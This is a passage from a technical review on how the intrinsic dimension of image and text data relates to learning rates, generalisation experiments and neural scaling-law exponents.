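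If $d$ is the number of pixels, the measured exponents would require about 157 derivatives for MNIST and 154 for CIFAR-10. Spigler and colleagues found this implausible and instead estimated $d$ from how fast the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the dataset grows. MNIST behaved like points on a 15-dimensional sphere and CIFAR-10 like points on a 35-dimensional one, which lowers the required smoothness to 3 and 1.75 derivatives. The normal bundle estimate of 152 dimensions for MNIST would require about 30 derivatives.

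This does not establish that the low values are right, because the formula assumes a target that is equally rough in every direction, and a learning curve determines only the ratio $s/d$. An exponent of 0.4 is equally consistent with a target that has 3 derivatives in 15 dimensions and one that has 30 in 150. Estimates of the dimension of text from scaling laws have the same ambiguity. Spigler and colleagues cite exponents of 0.06 to 0.09 for language models. Setting the exponent equal to $1/d$ implies a dimension of 11 to 17, while setting it equal to $2/d$ implies 22 to 33.

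### Few projections, locality and composition

A function can also be easy to learn because it depends on only a few weighted sums of the input coordinates. Suppose $f(x) = g(Ax)$, where the matrix $A$ computes $k$ such sums. The average brightness of a photograph is an example with $k = 1$. Once a learner has found the right sums, $k$ replaces $d$ in the rate. Favero reports that two-layer networks can find them if their internal features change enough during training.

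Few visual tasks depend on only a few weighted sums of pixels. A cat can appear anywhere in a picture and in many poses, so no short list of such sums identifies it. Bronstein and colleagues reject the assumption that a few weighted sums are enough in most real applications, because distant parts of an input depend on one another in complicated ways.

Locality is a more plausible assumption for images. Favero studied targets that are sums of functions of small patches,

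$$f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a block of neighbouring coordinates. A kernel method that uses patches of $p$ coordinates, at least as large as the target's own, learns such a function with a squared error of about $n^{-a/p}$, where $a$ measures the smoothness of the $g_i$. The size of the whole image does not affect the exponent.

If the patches have 9 coordinates and $a = 3$, halving the squared error takes 8 times as much data. A kernel that looks at all 3,072 coordinates at once would need $2^{1024}$ times as much, or about $10^{308}$, even though the target is just as local. Using the same function on every patch, as convolutional networks do, reduces the error by a constant factor but does not change the exponent. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous, but Favero also proves a version of the result under additional assumptions.

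A sum over patches cannot represent how the patches fit together. A picture with two eyes, a nose and a mouth in the wrong places would score as highly as a face. Compositional functions can represent the arrangement, as in

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) = g\big(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)\big).$$

This function has four inputs, but each of its components has only two. Each component would still have only two inputs in a tree with 1,024 inputs. Deep networks can represent these functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones, and in principle the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the input dimension.

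A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. Favero found that a very wide convolutional network whose features stay fixed during training needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the input dimension, even when the target function comes from a network with the same structure. Favero and collaborators then tested networks whose features change during training. On artificial data built from a hierarchy of rules, the number of examples these networks needed grew only polynomially with the dimension.

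The theory predicts that diffusion models trained on a small number of examples from such hierarchies will generate samples that are coherent locally but inconsistent as a whole. Experiments on text and images confirmed this, which supports the idea that natural data have a hierarchical structure. However, the results don't give an exponent for photographs that could be compared with $1/d$.

Symmetry under shifts of the whole image offers a smaller gain. Favero cites a result that building a group of symmetries into a kernel can reduce the data requirement by a factor equal to the size of the group. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 shifts, so the factor would be about a thousand, which is tiny compared with a multiplier of $10^{45}$. Small local shifts that vary across the image form a much larger group and can give an exponential gain.

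### Densities whose rates ignore dimension

Generative models learn the distribution of the images themselves, so simple labels don't help them. The standard error rate for estimating a Lipschitz density in $d$ dimensions from $n$ examples is $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) obtains a much better rate by assuming that distant pixels are independent given the pixels between them.

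The dependence between pixels can be described with a Markov random field, a graph that links pixels that may depend on each other directly. A clique is a set of pixels that are all linked. The density of the images is then a product of functions, one for each clique that isn't part of a larger one, and a neural network can learn each function separately. If no clique has more than $r$ pixels, the error in the estimated density falls as $n^{-1/(4+r)}$ with $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. A method too slow to run in practice reaches $n^{-1/(2+r)}$, which is close to the best possible.

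For greyscale CIFAR-10 images, Vandermeulen and colleagues link each pixel to those within two steps, diagonals included. The largest cliques are then 3 by 3 blocks of pixels, so $r = 9$. Their theorem gives a rate of $n^{-1/(r+4)} = n^{-1/13}$ (a corollary in the paper states $n^{-1/9}$, which appears to omit the 4). At the theorem's rate, halving the error takes about 8,000 times as much data, compared with $2^{1026}$ times as much for an unstructured density on 1,024 pixels.

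Their evidence for the small cliques comes from 100 random images. The values of two pixels a few steps apart were clearly correlated, but the correlation almost disappeared among images with similar values at a pixel next to one of the two. This is weak evidence, since uncorrelated pixels can still be dependent and the test covers only a few pairs.

Vandermeulen and colleagues also give an example with larger cliques. To predict a missing region in a 640 by 427 photograph, they consider a border 12 pixels wide more reasonable than a one-pixel border, and suggest linking pixels up to six steps apart. The cliques then have 49 pixels and the rate is $n^{-1/53}$. An effective dimension of about 50 is no lower than the distance-based estimates for ImageNet.

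The theorem also assumes that the data have a positive density everywhere in pixel space. This contradicts the literal manifold hypothesis, under which they have no density there. Vandermeulen and colleagues see manifolds and the graph as complementary, because manifolds describe strong dependence between neighbouring pixels and the graph describes independence between distant ones. They leave a theory that combines the two for future work.

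### Worst cases and actual labels

One objection to the exponential bounds is that they describe the hardest function in a class of functions, which nobody needs to learn in practice. A function made of random bumps in every quadrant has little in common with one that identifies pictures of cats.

The kernel experiments of Spigler and colleagues support this reply. They broke the real labels down into the components that the kernel learns, ordered from easiest to hardest, and assumed that $n$ examples determine about the first $n$. The energy in the remaining components predicted exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1. The calculation uses only the kernel, the images and the labels, with no dimension, and it shows that the labels are concentrated in components that are easy to learn.

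A label may also depend on far fewer directions than the image does. The slant of a 7 and the thickness of its stroke add to the dimension of MNIST without changing which digit it is. If the label depends on only $k$ directions, an ideal learner discovers them and needs only enough examples for $k$ dimensions. A nearest-neighbour method that uses ordinary pixel distance still needs enough for all $d$, because two 7s that differ in slant are far apart in pixel distance. A dataset could therefore have dimension 152 and still be easy to classify, and its intrinsic dimension would then be a poor guide to the number of labelled examples needed.

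This defence does not extend to image generators, which have to reproduce slant and stroke thickness too. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation for their success. Near a smooth manifold, as near the flat plane in the earlier example, the log density of noisy images contains the term $-\lVert y\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $y$ is the displacement from the manifold. The term that describes how probability is spread along the manifold does not grow as $\sigma$ shrinks. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the factor $1/\sigma^2$ is 10,000, so a diffusion model can place its samples on the manifold with a much less accurate score than it needs to get their frequencies right. A generator could thus produce convincing pictures without having learned the distribution, and its success would not contradict the slow rates for learning distributions.

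Estimating the manifold also takes many examples. Azangulov and colleagues cite $n^{-b/d}$ as the best possible rate for estimating a $d$-dimensional manifold with $b$ derivatives from $n$ examples. With $b = 10$ and $d = 152$, halving the error would still take about 38,000 times as many images.

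## Experiments on dimension and generalisation

The theoretical rates describe worst cases, so they do not show whether networks trained in practice need more examples when the data have a higher intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this, partly on images whose intrinsic dimension they could limit.

### Dog pictures with a chosen number of inputs

They used the BigGAN image generator again, this time to make 32 by 32 colour pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles. They made four datasets, leaving 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's random inputs free to give each dataset a different upper limit on its dimension. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional classifier, on increasing numbers of pictures from each dataset. Each network trained until it fitted all its training pictures, and then they measured its error on 1,700 new ones. Datasets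 with more free inputs needed more training pictures to reach the same error.

They then kept all 128 inputs free and resized the pictures to sizes from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels. The number of coordinates rose from 768 to 196,608, but the error curves hardly changed.

The theory predicts the second result, but the test is not very demanding, because the resizing method enlarges a picture by copying pixels. This stretches all distances equally and adds no new variation.

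The first result has a confound, because freeing more inputs increases the spread of the pictures as well as their dimension. With 16 free inputs, the pictures of one breed look much alike, so the two breeds form tight clusters that are easy to separate. With 128, the pictures vary more and the clusters spread towards each other. A stricter test would change the dimension while holding the total spread fixed.

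*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) reuses the design with ten dog breeds and 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. It varies how strongly a ResNet-18 changes its internal features during training, and an intermediate strength gave the best accuracy across the datasets. Accuracy therefore also depends on training choices unrelated to the data's dimension.

### Photographs, added noise and letters

For real data, Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on the resized pairs of classes mentioned earlier, from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The estimated dimension rose in that order for every number of neighbours they tried, and the number of examples needed generally rose too. But the error curves crossed at several points when training sets were small, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer in difficulty than their estimates suggested. They concluded that dimension matters but is not the only factor.

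Next they trained classifiers on the CIFAR-10 images with 256 to 2,560 directions of noise added. The number of examples needed largely increased with the noise and the estimated dimension. But here too the noise changed more than the dimension. The paper describes the noise as replacing randomly chosen pixel values, and replacing 2,560 of 3,072 values destroys most of the picture, so a classifier would do worse even if dimension had no effect.

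The last test avoids that problem. It uses FONTS, a dataset of letters in various typefaces, with up to four transformations that don't hide the letter: scaling, translation, rotation and shearing. With five neighbours, the estimated dimension was 3.2 with no transformations and 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4 with one, two, three and four. The number of examples needed again generally rose with the estimates.

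They also compared their estimates for whole datasets with the best published accuracy at the time.

| Dataset | Classes | MLE estimate, k = 20 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 13 | 99.84% |
| SVHN | 10 | 19 | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 23 | 93.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 26 | 99.37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 43 | 88.55% |

The estimates rank eight of the ten pairs of datasets correctly by difficulty. The number of classes does about as well, ranking seven pairs correctly and tying on the other three.

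This comparison cannot isolate the effect of dimension, as CIFAR-100 shows. Its estimated dimension is slightly lower than that of CIFAR-10, yet classification accuracy is six points lower. Both datasets contain the same kind of small photograph, but a CIFAR-100 classifier has to choose among 100 classes instead of 10, with a tenth as many training images per class.

### Natural and medical images

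Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, made the tasks more alike by turning eleven datasets into two-class problems. These were the same four natural datasets and seven sets of medical scans, such as brain MRI with and without tumours. They trained six convolutional networks on 500 to 1,750 images from each dataset, tested them on 750 more, and estimated dimension with the MLE at 20 neighbours.

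For both photographs and medical scans, the test loss typically rose with the estimated dimension of the dataset. It rose more steeply for scans, and at the same dimension and sample size, networks did much worse on scans than on photographs.

Konz and Mazurowski attribute the gap between the groups to what they call label sharpness. For two images $x_j$ and $x_k$ with labels $y_j$ and $y_k$ of 0 or 1, it is

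$$\hat K = \max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert},$$

computed over 1,000 images. This is one divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels. It was about 2.5 times higher for the medical sets, which makes sense, since a small tumour changes the label of a scan but few of its pixels. Adding it to the theoretical bound gives

$$\log L \approx -\frac{1}{d}\log N + \log \hat K + a,$$

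where $L$ is the test loss, $N$ the number of training images and $a$ a constant.

For all six networks, this formula fitted the results better than one without label sharpness. This is weaker evidence for the role of sharpness than it looks, because sharpness is high for nearly all the medical sets and low for the natural ones, so any other property that separates the two groups would also improve the fit. The formula also cannot explain why the medical curve is steeper, because the $\log\hat K$ term moves a curve of log loss up or down without changing its slope.

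Two of the datasets show that the task matters. CIFAR-10 and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays on which the classifier is trained to detect fluid around the lungs, have nearly the same estimated dimension, 15 to 17. With 9,250 training images, the six networks had losses of 0.08 to 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 to 0.77 on CheXpert. A classifier that gives every image a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

Two tasks used images from one set of head CT scans. Detecting any bleeding had a label sharpness of 2.1 (in units of $10^{-4}$), and detecting one particular type, epidural bleeding, had 1.45. All six networks were more accurate on the epidural task, as its lower sharpness predicted. The paper reports that all six also had a lower loss on it, but its table shows a higher loss for two of them. The dimension of the images could not have predicted these differences, because it does not depend on the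 labels.

Konz and Mazurowski also resized their images to between 32 and 512 pixels a side. Neither the estimated dimension nor the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on the medical sets changed much. This supports the finding that the number of pixels has little effect. It also casts doubt on the idea that ImageNet's estimate fell so far in the two-class tests mainly because the images were shrunk, although samples this small may be too sparse for fine detail to affect the estimate.

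### Reading a dimension off a scaling law

If dimension sets the rate at which error falls, then dimension can be estimated from a measured rate. A network's test loss often follows a scaling law, falling as $N^{-\alpha}$ with the number of parameters $N$, or as $n^{-\alpha}$ with the number of training examples $n$. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that $\alpha$ is about $4/d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

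Their argument starts with networks built from ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions. Suppose a network with $N$ parameters divides a $d$-dimensional manifold into about $N$ cells. Each cell then has a width of about $s = N^{-1/d}$. A straight-line approximation to a smooth function across a cell is off by about $s^2$, so the squared error is about

$$s^4 = N^{-4/d}.$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, gives the same exponent after subtracting the loss that even a perfect model would have. If the network were constant on each cell, its error would be $s$ instead of $s^2$, and the exponent would be $2/d$.

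To test the formula, they generated data with randomly initialised "teacher" networks that depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated $d$ from the students' last hidden layer, mainly with TwoNN, and it closely matched $4/\alpha$. Simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 also fitted the formula well. Here $d$ is the dimension of what the network computes from the data, which can be far lower than the dimension of the images themselves.

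Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the number of training examples. The distance from a test point to the nearest training example shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, which again gives an exponent of $4/d$ if the network interpolates linearly between examples. Their teacher–student tests, with 2 to 9 inputs, matched this closely. They describe the relationship on standard image datasets as "less clear".

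Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved bounds for transformers that assume only that the function to learn is Lipschitz. The exponents are $2/(2+d)$ for data and $2/d$ for model size. They then trained language models of 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple children's stories, using datasets whose sizes spanned a factor of a thousand. The observed data exponents lay between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the values their formula gave for each dataset's estimated dimension.

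Agreement to within 0.02 is a loose test. Inverting the formula gives $d = 2/\alpha - 2$, so an exponent of 0.12 implies about 15 dimensions, 0.10 implies 18 and 0.14 implies 12. Such agreement does rule out a dimension of 100, for which the formula gives an exponent of 0.02, but only if the formula is right.

### The same text, from 5 dimensions to 53

The table converts published exponents for language models into dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues measured the first two in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured the others in 2022 for the Chinchilla model.

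| Exponent | α | Dimension as 4/α | Dimension by Havrilla and Liao's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, model size | 0.076 | 53 | 26 |
| Kaplan, data | 0.095 | 42 | 19 |
| Chinchilla, model size | 0.34 | 12 | 6 |
| Chinchilla, data | 0.28 | 14 | 5 |

The result varies by a factor of two to three depending on the formula, and by a factor of up to five depending on the study. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which also uses $2/\alpha$ for model size, attributes the difference between 26 and about 6 to Kaplan's large models having been trained on too little data, and considers the lower figure more meaningful.

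Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss remains however good the model is. A second cause of the difference between the exponents is that the Chinchilla formula includes a constant for this loss and Kaplan's does not. If a share $q$ of the total loss is removable and falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, the total falls at that point as if its exponent were $q\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $q = 22\%$, the apparent exponent is 0.075, almost exactly Kaplan's. The two studies could therefore describe much the same curve, even though their exponents imply dimensions of 12 and 53.

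Direct estimates do not settle the matter either, because they depend more on how the tokens were sampled than on the choice of formula. Sharma and Kaplan took the smallest GPT-2's vectors for the last token of each of 10,000 texts and found a dimension above 90 in most layers, but the tokens of a single passage gave about 7. Mabrok's estimates for the same size of GPT-2, from 1,800 tokens, peaked at about 20. Havrilla and Liao sampled 32 tokens from each document and got roughly 13 to 20, depending on the model and passage length.

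Sharma and Kaplan consider the gap between 53 and 90 consistent with their theory because they present $4/d$ as a lower bound on the exponent $\alpha$. The dimension $d$ must then be at least $4/\alpha$, which is 53 here, so a higher direct estimate cannot contradict the theory.

### What else sets the exponent

A function that is simpler than a generic one of the same dimension is quicker to learn. Sharma and Kaplan showed this by adding two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two input counts, but $4/\alpha$ matched only the larger one, because the student could learn the two teachers separately.

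*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues, 2026), a particle physics study, gives the clearest test on data of known dimension. It trained networks to predict how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. For collisions that produce two top quarks and a Higgs boson, exactly five numbers determine the answer, and the data contain almost no noise. The formula predicts a data exponent of at least 0.8. The measured exponents were 1.7 to 1.9, which would imply a dimension of only 2.1 to 2.3.

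The exponents for model size depended on the amount of training data. They were 0.60 with 100 training examples, 1.0 with 10,000 and 1.85 with 100,000, which convert to 6.7, 4.0 and 2.2 dimensions for the same collisions. TwoNN gave the correct dimension, 5, when applied to the last hidden layer of sufficiently large networks.

The exponent also depends on the network and the stage of training. Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent on CIFAR-10 rose with the width of the network up to a critical width. When a small network has plenty of data, the part of the loss due to the finite sample falls as $1/n$ whatever the dataset, so setting $\alpha = 1$ in the formula would give every dataset a dimension of 4.

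Power laws can also arise without a manifold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple model in which a network learns the components of a function in order, strongest first. If the energy in the unlearned components falls as a power of the number learned, the loss follows a power law. For example, if $n$ examples determine the first $n$ components of a rough function on a circle and leave an energy of $n^{-0.1}$, then $\alpha = 0.1$ and the formula $4/\alpha$ gives a dimension of 40, although a circle has dimension 1.

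*Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) gives an extreme case, modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, the modulus, like hours on a clock. The internal vectors that a network learns for this task have no intrinsic dimension in the usual sense, but estimators return a plausible number once the vectors are perturbed. The fitted exponent was stable for any one modulus but changed by half across moduli.

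The two-class results of Konz and Mazurowski show how much exponents can differ between datasets with about the same estimated dimension. Comparing their losses at 1,000 and 9,250 images gives exponents of 0.5 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 0.05 to 0.25 for CheXpert. These exponents convert to 4 to 8 dimensions for the photographs and 16 to 82 for the X-rays. Two sample sizes are too few for a precise exponent, but the ranges do not overlap.

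Some evidence does tie the exponent to the inputs rather than the task. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones, the loss changed but the exponent did not. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images, however, changed how the loss fell with more data. If this holds generally, the data's geometry would determine how fast the loss falls, and the labels would determine where it starts. That would also explain why CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 despite its similar dimension.

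*The Geometric Wall* (2026) found a similar division in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. On artificial manifolds of at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, explaining 51% of the variation against 23% for intrinsic dimension. In the layers of a real model, Gemma 2 9B, the analysis could not separate the effects of dimension and curvature.

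Clustering can measure a rate without labels or a network. The squared distance from points to their nearest cluster centre should fall as $k^{-2/d}$ with the number of clusters $k$. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) found that power laws fitted its datasets well, and used the exponents to estimate dimension. This method removes the influence of the task, but measures the data only at the fairly coarse scale of the clusters.

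### Ranking datasets with a biased estimator

An estimator that returns 20 for a 100-dimensional dataset could still be useful if it returned 25 for a harder one. Pope and colleagues' added-noise experiment is the best evidence that this can work. The estimates were only about a tenth of the true dimension, but they were in the right order across all six noise levels.

These six datasets had the same base images and the same sample size, so the bias affected them in much the same way. ImageNet, however, is about 25 times the size of CIFAR-10, and more data raise the estimate. The order can also become unreliable when the estimator reaches its ceiling. The MLE did not distinguish basenji pictures with 64 free inputs from those with 128, although the classifier tests indicate that pictures with more free inputs are harder to learn from. Changing the estimator can also change the order. TwoNN,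 for example, gave a higher estimate for MNIST than for CIFAR-100.

A low estimate can predict difficulty better than the true dimension, because a learner that relies on nearby examples benefits from more data only as fast as the distance to the nearest example shrinks. On the 50-dimensional sphere discussed earlier, ten times as many points reduce that distance by 6%, as expected in 37 dimensions. The distance-based estimate of 34 to 36 is too low for the sphere's dimension, but it nearly matches the benefit of more data at that sample size.

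None of these experiments used a model-based estimator, so it is unknown whether the much higher dimension estimates from diffusion models would rank datasets better or worse. Konz and Mazurowski's results suggest that the choice of estimator may matter less than the labels. In their experiments, estimated dimension predicted difficulty within natural images and within medical images, but not across the two groups.

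Predicting how much data a task needs requires the numerical value of the dimension. Under the $4/d$ rule, halving the loss takes $2^{d/4}$ times as many examples, about 90 times for 26 dimensions and $3\times10^{11}$ times for 152. Even a reasonable estimate can give a poor forecast. For the CIFAR-10 pair in Konz and Mazurowski's tests, 16 dimensions would imply that going from 1,000 to 9,250 images cuts the loss by a factor of 1.7, but the loss fell by a factor of 3 to 9. Training on several subsets of the data and extending the loss curve is a better way to make such a forecast, and it requires no estimate of dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the extended curve is reliable only while the training conditions stay the same.
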